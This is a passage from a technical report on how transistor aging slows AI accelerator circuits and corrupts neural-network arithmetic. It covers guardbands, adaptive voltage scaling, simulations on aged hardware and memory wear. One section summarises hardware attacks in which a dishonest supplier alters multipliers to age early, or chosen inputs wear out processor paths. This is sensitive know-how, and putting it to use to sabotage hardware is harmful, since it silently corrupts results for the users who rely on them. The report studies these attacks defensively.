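A signal crosses many gates in a clock cycle, and their individual deviations partly cancel. The earlier chain of thirty gates has a delay of 450 picoseconds and a slack of 50. If each gate is counted as one transistor, with a mean shift of 50 millivolts and a standard deviation of 14, the simple delay formula gives an average slowdown of 1.7 picoseconds per gate, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average slowdowns add up to 50 picoseconds over the chain. If the deviations are independent, their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of gates, so for the chain it is 0.5 × √30, or just under 3 picoseconds. The spread therefore falls from about 30 percent of the mean slowdown for a single gate to about 6 percent for the chain.

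That is less reassuring for a whole chip than for a single path. An accelerator has thousands of multiply-accumulate units, each with many nearly critical paths, so a million paths in total is a reasonable guess. The slowest of a million independent paths typically lies almost five standard deviations from the mean. In this example, it slows by about 64 picoseconds rather than 50.

The difference in lifetime is larger than one would guess from those two numbers. Suppose the mean shift reaches 50 millivolts after ten years and grows with the exponent n = 1/4 in the compact law. The typical path then uses up its slack after ten years. The slowest of the million paths uses up its slack after a little under four years, when the mean shift is only about 39 millivolts. Real paths share gates, so they are not independent, but even with only a thousand independent paths, the first one runs out of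 slack after about five years.

By the same arithmetic, the lateness of the worst path would differ by only a picosecond or so among chips with the same history, but the worst path would be a different one on each chip. The inputs that trigger the first errors would therefore vary from chip to chip, and a test that exercises the weak path on one chip could miss it on the next.

For a real circuit, engineers have to simulate these combinations. *SMART* (Esshaghi, Es'haghi and colleagues, 2026) draws a random number of traps and a random initial offset for every transistor in a gate, calculates how the gate's delay varies, and trains a machine-learning model to predict the result without repeating the simulation for every gate. The method cut the analysis time by about 95 percent, with an average error of 1.6 percent. However, that error is relative to a slower simulation, and the test circuits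 came from ISCAS85, a benchmark set from 1985 whose circuits are many orders of magnitude smaller than an accelerator.

### Workload, heat and position

Traps are distributed randomly among transistors, but the stress that fills them depends on the chip's workload. Aging is especially uneven when a circuit holds the same value for weeks.

In a chain of inverters (gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and the reverse) with a fixed input, negative BTI wears the p-type transistor only in every second gate. Later, a change in one direction passes through all the worn transistors, while a change in the other direction passes through none. Clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock to an idle block, creates this situation because the block's transistors hold whatever values they had when the clock stopped.

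The numbers going into a multiplier also affect how its transistors age. Heidary and Joardar give the example of 100 × 1 and −100 × −1, which have the same product but stress different transistors. They propose a small circuit that flips both signs when this would spare the most worn transistors. In their simulations, this extended the multiplier's life by up to 75 percent, with end of life defined as the point when any transistor's current has fallen by half. The simulations also showed that stress varied widely among the p-type transistors of one common multiplier design but was nearly uniform in a simple adder.

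To study how unevenly a neural network stresses a chip, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, fed recorded inputs from a neural network into a simulated systolic array, the kind of grid found in a TPU, for 512,000 clock cycles. On a representative critical path, most gates had duty factors between 0.4 and 0.6 and toggle rates between 0.006 and 0.009, or one switch every 110 to 170 cycles. Other critical paths looked similar. They concluded that wear along a path converges toward the mean, and used average values in the rest of their work.

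That is good evidence that ordinary inference does not concentrate extreme stress on a few gates on the critical paths. Transistors still vary randomly even under identical stress, however, and the result provides little information about idle circuits. The two types of transistor also wear differently, even with balanced inputs. At a constant supply of 0.9 volts, the model predicts a ten-year shift of 73 millivolts for p-type transistors, three quarters of it from BTI, and 46 millivolts for n-type transistors, all of it from hot carriers.

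Averages can also mislead when the load comes in bursts. In *Analysis of Functional Errors Produced by Long-Term Workload-Dependent BTI Degradation*, Duch, Peón-Quirós and colleagues simulated a small 32-nanometre processor for medical sensors, which works briefly and then sleeps. Replacing each transistor's real pattern of stress and rest with its average duty factor produced errors of up to 40 percent in the threshold shift after ten minutes, because a long rest lets most traps empty. They consider the average acceptable for continuous processing. An accelerator that serves requests around the clock is probably closer to that case, but one that idles every night may not be.

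Temperature also differs across a chip. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay, 2026) cites differences of 10 to 15 °C within modern chips. With the larger of Wang's activation energies for negative BTI, transistors at 125 °C shift by almost a quarter more than those at 110 °C. Because the shift grows slowly with time, the hotter transistors reach any given shift in less than half the time. The same applies to two chips in a server if one gets warmer air.

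Grinshpun and colleagues simulated signals passing between a hot block and a cooler one in a 16-nanometre FinFET technology. When the sending side was hotter, the signal arrived 31 to 41.5 picoseconds late in a 1,000-picosecond clock cycle. When the receiving side was hotter, its clock pulse arrived up to 4 picoseconds too late, and the register could store the next value instead of the current one. Uniform aging would rarely cause this second error, because the clock and the data would slow down together. Cutting the activity on the cooler side from 50 to 10 percent changed the results by at most 1.5 picoseconds, so workload mattered much less than heat in this circuit.

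These results are less alarming than they may seem. The simulated paths had no slack when new, so almost any slowdown would have counted as a violation. Every case also had a 15 °C difference between the blocks, and without a case at uniform temperature to compare against, it is hard to tell how much of the lateness comes from that difference.

A unit's position in a systolic array affects how it ages when some units do more work than others. If a matrix is narrower than the array, the units at the edge may multiply only zeros. Language models mostly use large matrices whose dimensions are multiples of the array's, which should keep this imbalance small.

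In *The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays*, Ramadan, Shomron and Gabbay (2025) found in simulations that the elements of a systolic array age at different rates, which causes both persistent and occasional faults in its arithmetic. When fewer than 1 percent of events failed, the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, fell by 32 to 50 percent. When about 0.8 percent failed, the accuracy of a compressed vision transformer (an image classifier built somewhat like a language model) fell by almost 90 percent.

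A failure rate of 0.8 percent is very high, however. At that rate, a chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second would produce more than a trillion wrong results every second, and the operator would almost certainly notice. The simulation shows that these models can't tolerate such a rate, but it is much weaker evidence that a chip in service would ever reach it. Ramadan and colleagues also report that changes to the hardware and the design process can prevent the problem with little increase in area and power.

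### Defects that grow in use

Sound transistors wear out at different rates, and a chip can also leave the factory with a latent defect, a flaw too small to cause an error at first. A wire may be too thin at one point, a connection between two layers may have a small void, or the oxide may have a thin spot. Current, heat and voltage make the flaw worse until a signal arrives late or not at all.

The thin spot shows how closely the two processes are related. The oxide in a modern transistor is about a nanometre thick, and Kaczer and colleagues note that a few defects can bridge it and let current leak through. Such defects build up in sound oxide over many years. A thin spot fails earlier because it takes fewer defects to bridge it.

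Wear in sound transistors slows the whole chip by a few percent along a roughly known curve, and designers size the guardband for it. A latent defect affects one place on one chip, can add far more delay than any guardband covers, and cannot be predicted from the fleet's average wear. A fault that first appears after two years in a data centre is therefore not, by itself, evidence that ordinary aging has used up the guardband.

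Manufacturers try to find latent defects through burn-in, which means running chips at raised voltage and temperature before shipment, typically for hours, and discarding those that fail. This removes chips that would otherwise have failed in their first weeks or months. Such early failures are why failure rates tend to start high, before staying low for years and rising again as sound parts wear out. A burn-in equivalent to three months of use will miss a flaw that needs the equivalent of three years to cause an error. It will also miss a flaw that causes errors only for inputs that the factory's tests don't include.

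Burn-in uses up some of the life of sound transistors. With Wang's constants for negative BTI (m = 5.5, n = 0.25 and E_a = 0.18), an hour at 125 °C and a voltage 20 percent above normal causes the same shift as about 47 days at 75 °C and normal voltage. Part of that shift recovers before the chip reaches a customer. But the slowest traps stay filled, so a chip at time zero already has some wear, and the steepest part of its BTI curve may be over.

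### Aging on purpose

An attacker could try to make a circuit wear unevenly. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, assume a dishonest factory or supplier of circuit designs that alters the multipliers before the chip is manufactured. The altered circuit still calculates correctly when new and passes its tests, but some transistors are under stress much more of the time.

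One study simulated wear in a 22-nanometre technology, with a guardband that covers four years of natural aging, and ran several models with the resulting errors. Accuracy stayed nearly constant until the extra delay exceeded the guardband, and then it fell. After four years, the average accuracy loss was 51 percent for image classifiers, 26 percent for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14 percent for transformers. The transformer test used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, a task on which guessing is right about half the time.

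In Heidary and Joardar's simulation, up to 16 percent of all possible inputs to the altered 8-bit multiplier produced a late signal by the end of four years. The unaltered circuit made no timing errors in that time, because the guardband was set to cover natural wear. This is far from a demonstration on a shipped accelerator. Heidary and Joardar did not manufacture an altered chip, and an attacker would need access to the design or the factory. The simulation also includes only negative BTI and a fixed guardband, and a chip that raises its supply voltage as it slows would postpone the errors.

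An attacker could wear out parts of an unaltered chip by choosing the computations it runs. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes malicious inputs that wear out particular data paths in a general-purpose processor to silently corrupt someone else's results. Accelerators are probably harder to attack this way. Someone who sends text to a language model has little control over the numbers that reach any one multiplier, because those numbers also depend on the model's weights and other users' requests run on the same hardware.

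## From a slower transistor to a wrong bit

A worn transistor switches later than a new one, but it still switches completely. Most of a worn chip's arithmetic therefore stays exactly right, but the errors that appear are sudden and often large.

### Why results stay exact

The simplest logic gate, the inverter, has two transistors. The p-type one connects the output wire to the supply, and the n-type one connects it to ground. Suppose the supply is 0.9 volts and the input is a 1, also 0.9 volts. The n-type transistor conducts, the p-type one is off, and the output wire drains to 0 volts. If electrical noise pulls the input down to 0.8 volts, the n-type transistor still conducts, the p-type one has only 0.1 volts across its gate and stays off, and the output still settles at 0. Each logic gate removes small voltage errors instead of passing them on, which engineers call signal restoration.

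A raised threshold makes just as little difference to the settled output. If the n-type transistor begins to conduct at 0.41 volts instead of 0.35, the wire still settles at 0 volts, only slightly later. A multiplier built from such gates still gives exactly 42 for 7 × 6 after ten years of wear, provided every signal reaches its register before the clock edge. In ordinary digital logic, wear therefore cannot make every product drift slightly off. (Some experimental accelerators add analogue currents instead, and there a threshold shift does change the sums slightly.) A developer who reran an evaluation on old chips that still had timing slack would see no effect of wear.

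A signal that misses the clock edge can cause an error of any size. The long paths in an adder are mostly carries. Suppose a running total is 65,535, which is sixteen 1s in binary, and the next product is 1. In the simplest kind of adder, the carry has to pass through all sixteen positions before it sets the seventeenth bit. If only that last bit is late, the register stores 0 instead of 65,536. Adding 1 to 65,534 changes only the lowest bit, so the same worn circuit gets that sum right. Accelerators use faster adders with shortcuts for the carry, but the high bits, where errors are largest, still tend to settle last.

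A late signal causes no error if the bit left on the wire by the previous calculation is already correct. Whether a worn path produces a wrong bit therefore depends on the inputs to both the previous calculation and the current one.

Whether a slower path produces a wrong bit also depends on momentary conditions. A path with 2 percent of slack left works while the supply voltage is steady but fails when thousands of multipliers start at once and the voltage dips. By the time an engineer repeats the calculation, the voltage has recovered and the result is correct. Heat usually slows a gate at a high supply voltage, because carriers move less easily in hot silicon, but at a low voltage it can speed the gate up, because it also lowers the threshold voltage. A marginal chip may therefore fail only when it is hot, or only when it has just started up and is still cold.

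Design software tends to make the onset of errors steeper. To save area and power, it uses smaller, slower gates on paths that have time to spare, which leaves many paths almost as slow as the slowest, or critical, path. *Aadam* (Ebrahimipour, Ghavami and colleagues, 2020) cites a benchmark circuit in which more than 10 million of the more than 100 million paths have at most about 5 percent slack. It adds that uneven aging can make a different path critical. An engineer who monitors only the slowest path of the new chip may therefore miss the one that becomes slowest as the chip ages.

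### The delay law

A gate's delay is the time its transistors need to charge or drain the wire at its output. The charge they have to move is proportional to the supply voltage V, and the current that moves it grows with the amount by which V exceeds the threshold. Dividing charge by current gives the usual approximation,

$$d \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{a}}.$$

The exponent a depends on the transistor. Ebrahimipour and colleagues use 2, which suits large transistors, and the simple model of Sarmadi and colleagues is equivalent to using 1 at a fixed supply voltage. A value of about 1.3 is common for short channels, in which carriers approach a top speed. Wear also makes the carriers less mobile, which this formula does not include.

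As an example, suppose the threshold is 0.35 volts, a = 1.3 and the shift is 60 millivolts. These are round numbers, not measurements of any product. At a supply of 0.9 volts, the shift reduces V − V_th from 0.55 to 0.49 volts, and the delay is multiplied by (0.55/0.49)^1.3, an increase of about 16 percent. At 0.6 volts, the shift reduces the difference from 0.25 to 0.19 volts, and the delay grows by about 43 percent. The increase also depends heavily on the exponent. At 0.9 volts, it is about 12 percent for a = 1 and 26 percent for a = 2.

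A lower voltage causes much less wear, so a chip that always runs at 0.6 volts is not the worst case. With Wang's voltage exponents for negative BTI, its threshold would shift by only 6 to 10 millivolts in the time that a chip at 0.9 volts shifts by 60, and its gates would slow by 3 to 6 percent. A chip that wears at 0.9 volts during busy hours and then drops to 0.6 volts to save power is worse off, because it keeps the threshold shift. It also lowers its clock speed at 0.6 volts, but a margin of 16 percent, which is ample at 0.9 volts, would be far too small at 0.6 volts.

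Wear also makes a gate more sensitive to supply noise. With the same illustrative values, a 5 percent dip in a 0.9-volt supply slows a new gate by about 6 percent and a worn one by almost 8 percent. A worn path has less slack and loses more of it in each dip, so the first errors will probably occur during dips.

A single path can begin to fail abruptly, but errors can still take years to spread across the chip because wear slows with time. Suppose the slowest path runs out of slack when the shift reaches 60 millivolts. Slowing the circuit by another 5 percent of its original delay, enough for the millions of slightly faster paths to fail too, takes a total shift of about 75 millivolts. If the shift grows as the fourth root of time, reaching 75 millivolts takes 2.4 times as long as reaching 60. A chip that makes its first timing error after two years would therefore reach 75 millivolts after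 nearly five. In between, it could make rare errors that an operator would find hard to reproduce.

### Guardbands and sign-off

A guardband made of extra time lowers the clock frequency, which Ebrahimipour and colleagues write as

$$f = \frac{1}{D(0) + D_{GB}},$$

where D(0) is the delay of the new circuit and D_GB is the guardband. If the slowest path takes 500 picoseconds when new and the designer expects it to slow by 16 percent, the guardband is 80 picoseconds and the chip runs at 1.72 gigahertz instead of 2.

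Designers settle the guardband at sign-off, the final check before manufacturing that every path meets the clock under the worst conditions they assume. *On Aging-Aware Signoff for Circuits With Adaptive Voltage Scaling* (Chan, Chan and Kahng, 2014) compares two ways of accounting for aging in that check. Designers can add one flat margin to every path, or they can model each type of gate as it will be after ten years and check the circuit with those slower gates. The flat margin is simpler, but it has to cover the type of gate that ages worst, and in the paper's tests it made circuits up to 15 percent larger. Chan and colleagues nevertheless thought the industry had largely moved to flat margins by the 28-nanometre generation.

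The assumed conditions can be severe. Chan and colleagues use 125 °C throughout, and one of their two scenarios keeps the transistors under continuous gate stress for ten years. When stress alternated with recovery, as it does in most working circuits, the BTI shift was only about 60 percent as large. If the shift grows as the fourth root of time, a guardband sized for ten years of continuous stress would last about 77 years under alternating stress.

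That figure covers only BTI and assumes that the designer kept the whole margin, but it is still a good reason to expect sound transistors in a conservatively designed chip to outlast the server. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* likewise describes guardbands as overly conservative, because sizing them properly requires data on how busy each part of the design will be. Designers have therefore looked for ways to avoid building in that excess margin from the start.

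### Raising the voltage as the chip slows

Adaptive voltage scaling starts the chip at a low supply voltage and raises the voltage only as needed. In the version that Chan and colleagues simulate, the chip checks its maximum frequency at intervals. If the frequency is below the target, a regulator raises the voltage one step at a time, and the chip checks again after each step until it meets the target.

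Offsetting a threshold shift takes a larger rise in supply voltage, because a higher supply also gives the transistors more charge to move. With the illustrative values above, a shift of 60 millivolts at 0.9 volts takes about 110 millivolts of extra supply. The higher voltage then speeds up BTI and hot-carrier aging, which requires still more voltage. It also increases power consumption, which can warm the chip and accelerate most kinds of aging further, as *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* notes.

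This loop complicates sign-off because the designer must assume a final voltage to design the circuit but can't know it until the circuit is designed. One cautious approach is to calculate wear at the highest voltage and delay at a low one. No chip would operate at both voltages at once, and circuits that Chan and colleagues designed this way were up to 38 percent larger than a reference design. Circuits designed with too little allowance for aging used up to 21 percent more power, because their voltage had to rise further. The chips still computed correct results in both cases, so with adaptive scaling, a mistaken forecast of aging mostly increases area or power use.

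That holds only up to the highest voltage the chip can use. The limit may come from the system around the chip or from electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal in its wires. In the 28-nanometre technology that Chan and colleagues studied, gates that started above 0.96 volts reached the limit within ten years of continuous stress. At the limit, the regulator can't raise the voltage any further, so the chip also needs a conventional guardband.

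Adaptive scaling also depends on its sensors. Chan and colleagues consider it impractical for any known monitor to capture the activity of every transistor, so each sensor's reading has to represent paths it does not measure. The worst path differs from chip to chip, and a sensor could register acceptable timing while a weaker path elsewhere is already late. The sensor also has to trigger slightly before the slack is gone, or the chip could make errors just before each scaling step.

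### Ten years of a simulated array

Xie and colleagues simulated what this process would do to an AI accelerator over ten years of use. They designed a systolic array of 256 by 256 units, with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit totals, in a commercial 14-nanometre FinFET technology. The clock period was 1.6 nanoseconds and the critical path took 1.542 nanoseconds when new, which left slack of just under 4 percent.

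They first extracted the 100 slowest paths and simulated the signal delays along them at many combinations of supply voltage and threshold shifts in the p-type and n-type transistors. A formula fitted to the results reproduced the delays to within about 0.06 picoseconds on average. They then simulated the ten years in steps. At each step, a model of BTI and hot-carrier aging calculated the threshold shifts from the voltages applied to the transistors so far, and the formula converted those shifts into a delay. Whenever the delay exceeded the clock period, they raised the supply voltage by 10 millivolts.

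Under the illustrative delay law, a shift of about 15 millivolts uses up the original slack. With typical exponents for the growth of wear, the array would reach that point after a few weeks to a few months. This design therefore has hardly any guardband for aging and depends on the regulator for almost all of its life.

Over the ten years, the supply rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts. The table compares the resulting threshold shifts with those at constant voltage.

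| Supply over ten years | p-type shift (mV) | n-type shift (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.90 V, ignoring recovery | 82.0 | 50.5 |
| Constant 0.90 V, with recovery | 73.1 | 46.1 |
| Rising from 0.90 to 1.02 V, with recovery | 105.3 | 85.1 |
| Constant 1.02 V, ignoring recovery | 130.7 | 105.2 |

Adaptive scaling kept the array on time, but it caused a large part of the wear it had to offset. Compared with a constant 0.90 volts, it added 32 millivolts to the p-type shift and 39 to the n-type shift, or 31 and 46 percent of the final values. The increase was larger for the n-type transistors, which fits the strong effect of voltage on hot-carrier damage. Average power over the ten years was 1.03 watts, compared with 0.85 watts at a constant 0.90 volts.

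Xie and colleagues criticise the common shortcut of calculating wear as if the chip had run at its final voltage from the first day. Their own estimates of the shifts are about 19 percent lower than the shortcut's. Chan and colleagues had recommended the shortcut after finding that it overstated the shift in a video-processing circuit by less than 10 millivolts. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the table's figures for a constant 1.02 volts also ignore recovery, which reduces the p-type shift by 11 percent at 0.90 volts. If recovery has the same proportional effect at 1.02 volts, it lowers the shift from 130.7 millivolts to about 116, and the changing voltage explains only the remaining 11 millivolts of the difference.

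The simulation probably understates the wear in a data centre, because it assumes an ambient temperature of 25 °C. NVIDIA (2022) gives a thermal qualification temperature of 87 °C for its H100 accelerator, averaged over the chip's sensors. With Wang's activation energies, negative BTI would be 2.4 to 3.3 times as large at 87 °C as at 25 °C, and n-type hot-carrier damage about 1.6 times as large. The simulation also leaves out positive BTI, gives every transistor the same average workload and uses the mean delay of the 100 slowest paths. Some paths would be slower than that mean because the shifts are uneven. However, an operator may well retire an accelerator before it is ten years old, and a commercial design may start with more than 4 percent of slack.

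### Letting some errors through

Xie and colleagues mainly propose breaking the feedback loop by raising the voltage less often. A neural network can tolerate some wrong bits, so the regulator could wait to raise the voltage until timing errors became frequent enough to reduce the model's accuracy.

Their example is LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights. They injected errors into one part of the model at a time and found the highest bit error rate that lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 0.5 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage. They then used the simulated circuit to calculate how late the critical path could become before it produced errors at that rate, and had the regulator wait until the path was that late.

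The parts of the model differed greatly. In a language model's attention step, query, key and value projections turn each token into numbers that the model compares and combines across the text. An output projection passes on the result. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using three more matrices called gate, up and down.

| Part of the model that sets the limit | Final supply (V) | p-type shift (mV) | n-type shift (mV) | Power saved |
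|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no errors allowed) | 1.02 | 105.3 | 85.1 | – |
| Output projection | 1.01 | 99.7 | 77.8 | 3.1% |
| Down matrix | 0.99 | 90.8 | 66.7 | 7.8% |
| Key projection | 0.94 | 79.0 | 52.1 | 14.3% |
| Each of the six other operations | 0.90 | 73.1 | 46.1 | 17.0% |

For the six operations in the last row, the regulator never raised the voltage in ten years. The chip still aged, but without the extra wear from a higher voltage. Xie and colleagues report an average power saving of 14 percent across the operations.

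An actual chip might save much less. The table treats each operation as if it had run alone on its own array for ten years, but an accelerator normally runs all of them in turn on the same worn transistors. Unless the chip could change its voltage between operations, the output projection would set the voltage limit for all of them, and the saving would be about 3 percent.

Under the illustrative delay law, the critical path of an array that stayed at 0.90 volts would take about 1.8 nanoseconds after ten years. The law somewhat overestimates the delay for this circuit, but even 1.7 nanoseconds would be well past the clock edge at 1.6. According to earlier work that Xie and colleagues cite, the tolerable bit error rate is between one in ten million and one in a thousand, depending on the operation. If the array delivers a 32-bit total from each of its 256 columns in every clock cycle, even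 the lowest of those rates means about half a million wrong bits per second.

Such a policy would make aging change a model's results by design. A new array has timing slack and makes no timing errors, so an evaluation run on it would measure the model with exact arithmetic. Within months the slack would be gone, and users would then get a model with arithmetic errors, at a rate that could grow for years. The operator would know about these errors and accept them, and no alarm would sound because the hardware would be working as intended.

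Only the accuracy budget would protect the model's behaviour, and it limits the loss on just one test of word prediction. That test does not measure whether the model still refuses a dangerous request, follows a long chain of reasoning or writes secure code. A loss of 0.5 percent, or about one answer in 200, is large compared with how often the rare behaviours counted by some safety tests occur. The budget also seems to apply to each operation separately, so a chip that allowed errors in all nine operations at once could exceed it.

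One member of the group works at T-Head Semiconductor, a chip company, but the paper reports only simulations and no product that uses the policy. The policy is commercially appealing because it saves power and extends the hardware's life, and an operator could adopt it without visibly changing the service.

### What manufacturers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell how much margin a commercial accelerator has. The H100 brief lists a base clock of 1,125 megahertz, a boost clock of 1,755 megahertz and a maximum power of 350 watts. The card halves its clock speed at 2 °C above its temperature limit and shuts down at 5 °C above it. The brief does not give a design lifetime, a supply voltage for the GPU or an allowance for aging. Published timing margins for other data-centre GPUs and for Google's TPUs are also hard to find.

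NVIDIA discloses more about its small modules for robots and industrial machines. *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* gives the standard Jetson AGX Orin module an operating lifetime of five years and the industrial version ten, or 87,000 hours at 85 °C. The industrial version is also about 10 percent slower, at 248 trillion operations per second instead of 275. A slower clock could extend a module's life, but NVIDIA does not attribute the longer lifetime to it, and the industrial module differs in other ways, including error correction for its memory. NVIDIA also does not explain what ends the operating lifetime, which could be the failure of a solder joint or of a transistor.

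The most detailed public account of aging using up a chip's margin concerns Intel desktop processors. Hannaford reports in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* that Intel traced crashes in these processors to a clock distribution circuit that was particularly vulnerable to aging at high voltage and temperature. Aging changed the share of each clock period that the signal spent high, which can leave too little time for logic that uses both the rising and the falling edge. Intel called the problem "Vmin shift", a rise in the lowest voltage at which the processor works reliably.

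Intel identified four causes of the excess stress. Some motherboards exceeded its power guidance, and one algorithm let the fastest processors keep running at high performance when they were already hot. Some control code requested high voltages too often and for too long, and some raised the voltage when the processor was idle or lightly loaded. Hannaford does not name the physical mechanism, but wear at high voltage during idle periods fits BTI better than hot-carrier aging.

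The case shows that a large manufacturer can misjudge how fast one vulnerable circuit will age, and that its own voltage control can contribute to the problem. It is weaker evidence about AI accelerators, which run at lower clock speeds and under different control software. The failures were also easy to notice because a single wrong bit can crash a desktop processor's operating system, whereas a multiplier in an accelerator mostly handles numbers that no program checks. Intel responded with a series of updates that limit the voltage, which should slow further wear but can't repair a processor that has already become unstable.

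## Experiments on aged neural-network hardware

An accelerator takes years to wear out, so researchers usually simulate an aged circuit, run a neural network on it and count the wrong answers. The errors depend on the kind of circuit. In worn logic, signals arrive late and registers store wrong bits. Worn memory cells lose their data more easily. Analog circuits, which represent numbers as voltages or currents, compute slightly different numbers as soon as their components change.

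### A digit classifier in worn logic

Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an entire small neural network gate by gate. The network identifies handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images. Its four layers have 30, 30, 10 and 10 neurons, and every neuron has its own multiply-accumulate unit. Design software turned the network into 1.32 million cells (gates, registers and similar building blocks) in a 14-nanometre FinFET technology.

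Sarmadi and colleagues used a physical model of BTI to calculate the threshold-voltage shift at each aging level, and a circuit simulator to convert the shifts into delays for each type of cell. They then simulated the signals in the aged circuit as it classified 500 images of digits, 50 of each digit. They did this for 21 aging levels at supply voltages of 0.8 and 0.6 volts.

The aging levels are duty factors, ranging from 0 percent for a new chip to 100 percent for continuous stress, the worst case. The threshold voltage shift is not proportional to the duty factor, so the 20 percent level does not mean a fifth of the chip's life or a fifth of its final wear.

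At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by about 30 percent at the 30 percent level and by up to 70 percent at the 35 percent level. At 0.6 volts, it fell by about 55 percent at the 20 percent level. Sarmadi and colleagues compared each layer's output with that of the new circuit and found that the number of wrong values mostly grew from layer to layer. It dipped slightly between the second and third layers because the non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero, which erases some errors. Many errors were also large. The circuit uses 16-bit numbers with ten bits for the whole part, so a late signal in the highest bit changes a value by 512.

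These losses depend heavily on the clock period. Sarmadi and colleagues set it to the new circuit's limit, 0.185 nanoseconds at 0.8 volts, which left no slack before aging began. When they lengthened it to 0.190 nanoseconds, or by 2.7 percent, accuracy stayed stable almost until the end of life. At 0.6 volts, a 3.3 percent longer period also preserved accuracy for much longer. Even the simulated array of Xie and colleagues, which has hardly any guardband, starts with more than 2.7 percent slack. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens without a guardband, but it does little to show that a chip with a normal guardband would lose any accuracy.

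Such a small change can cover most of a chip's wear, probably because much of the threshold shift is already present at low duty factors. If the shift depends on duty factor as it does on time, with an exponent between 1/6 and 1/4, a transistor at a 30 percent duty factor has 74 to 82 percent of the shift it would have under continuous stress. Moving to continuous stress therefore adds little delay. The test is also too small to reveal rare errors, since one more wrong answer in 500 changes accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

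### Retraining the network for a worn chip

Sarmadi and colleagues also tried to make the network tolerate late signals. They measured the error in each layer's output on the aged circuit, then added random noise of similar size while retraining the network. At 0.8 volts and the 45 percent aging level, the retrained network's accuracy was about 52 percent higher than the original's. Adding noise to the training updates helped on worn chips but reduced accuracy on chips with little wear.

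Retraining brought a modest practical gain. With noise added to the layer outputs and a cycle of 0.187 nanoseconds, the retrained network recovered its accuracy up to almost the 50 percent aging level. The original network did better with a cycle of 0.190 nanoseconds, so slowing the clock by 1.6 percent helped more than retraining. Retraining also changes the weights, so the retrained network would need its own evaluation.

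### Shorter numbers as the chip slows

In *Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs* (2021), Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues tried to prevent timing errors altogether. (NPU, short for neural processing unit, is another name for an AI accelerator.) They first simulated an 8-bit multiplier in a 14-nanometre technology, again with no guardband, and gave it a million random inputs. At a threshold shift of 20 millivolts, which might take one or two years, one of the two highest bits was wrong in about one multiplication in a thousand. They then flipped those bits at random in three image classifiers. Accuracy became unacceptable at about five flips per 10,000 multiplications, and it fell sooner in the deeper networks.

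Their remedy is quantization, which represents numbers with fewer bits. A carry has fewer positions to cross in a shorter number, so the result settles earlier in the clock cycle. As the transistors slow, the operator shortens the network's weights and activations (the values passed from one layer to the next) just enough to keep every signal on time. The table shows the remaining bits and the accuracy lost relative to 32-bit arithmetic for ten image classifiers.

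| Threshold shift (mV) | Activation bits | Weight bits | Average accuracy loss (%) | Largest loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 7.8 |

Salamin and colleagues calculated that a shift of 50 millivolts, their estimate for ten years, slows the multiply-accumulate unit by 23 percent. Their method lets the chip run at its full initial speed for those ten years without a guardband for aging, but reduces accuracy by 3 percent on average. The largest losses were all in SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, which presumably has less redundancy.

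The 23 percent slowdown and the 2.7 percent that was enough for the digit classifier come from different circuits and different methods. Salamin and colleagues calculated the delay of the slowest path with every transistor at its worst, whether or not any input uses that path, while Sarmadi and colleagues simulated only the paths that 500 images used. A manufacturer can't know which numbers its customers will multiply, so it has to plan for something closer to the larger figure.

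For evaluations, shortening the numbers is much better than letting errors occur, because the worn chip makes no timing errors and gives the same results as a new chip using the same short numbers. A developer could therefore evaluate all five versions on new hardware before deployment. A score for the 8-bit version alone would stop applying once the numbers were first shortened, perhaps within the first year.

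### Memory cells that hold the same bit

On-chip memory ages differently from the multipliers because a cell's wear depends on the data it stores. A standard memory cell has six transistors. Four form two inverters in a loop, each holding the other's output in place, and the other two connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it. The p-type transistor in one inverter is on and under BTI stress when the cell stores a 1, and the one in the other inverter is when the cell stores a 0.

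When a cell holds a 1 for years, one of its inverters weakens more than the other. This reduces the cell's noise margin, the amount of electrical noise it can withstand without flipping. Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *DNN-Life*, calculated that seven years of BTI reduces this margin by 10.8 percent if the cell stores each value half the time, and by 26.1 percent if it always stores the same one. The wear also changes the lowest voltage at which a cell keeps its bit. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes how to estimate a chip's past use by measuring that voltage.

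An accelerator can wear its weight memory unevenly because it loads the same weights in the same order for every input. Suppose each cell receives 20 bits in turn, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Hanif and Shafique showed that, by chance, more than 10 percent of the cells would hold one value at least 70 percent of the time.

This chance imbalance should almost disappear with a large language model. A model with 200 billion weights split over 32 chips has about 6.25 billion weights per chip. If these are stored as one byte each and pass through a 256-kilobyte weight memory, the size in one of Hanif and Shafique's simulations, every cell receives bits from about 24,000 different weights. Nearly all cells would then be within two percentage points of an even split if the bits were balanced overall, but often they aren't. For example, in the usual floating-point format, a weight between -2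 and 2 always has a 0 in the highest bit of its exponent, so the cells for that bit would hold a 0 almost all the time.

Hanif and Shafique propose a circuit that randomly inverts some of the weights as it writes them and restores them when it reads them. In their simulations, this kept all memory cells close to the minimum loss of 10.8 percent. Inverting every second write was less reliable. With AlexNet, an image classifier, stored as 32-bit numbers, it left 4 percent of cells with the greatest loss. With a small custom network on a TPU-like chip, it protected almost none of the cells, probably because each weight was written in the same form every time, either inverted or not.

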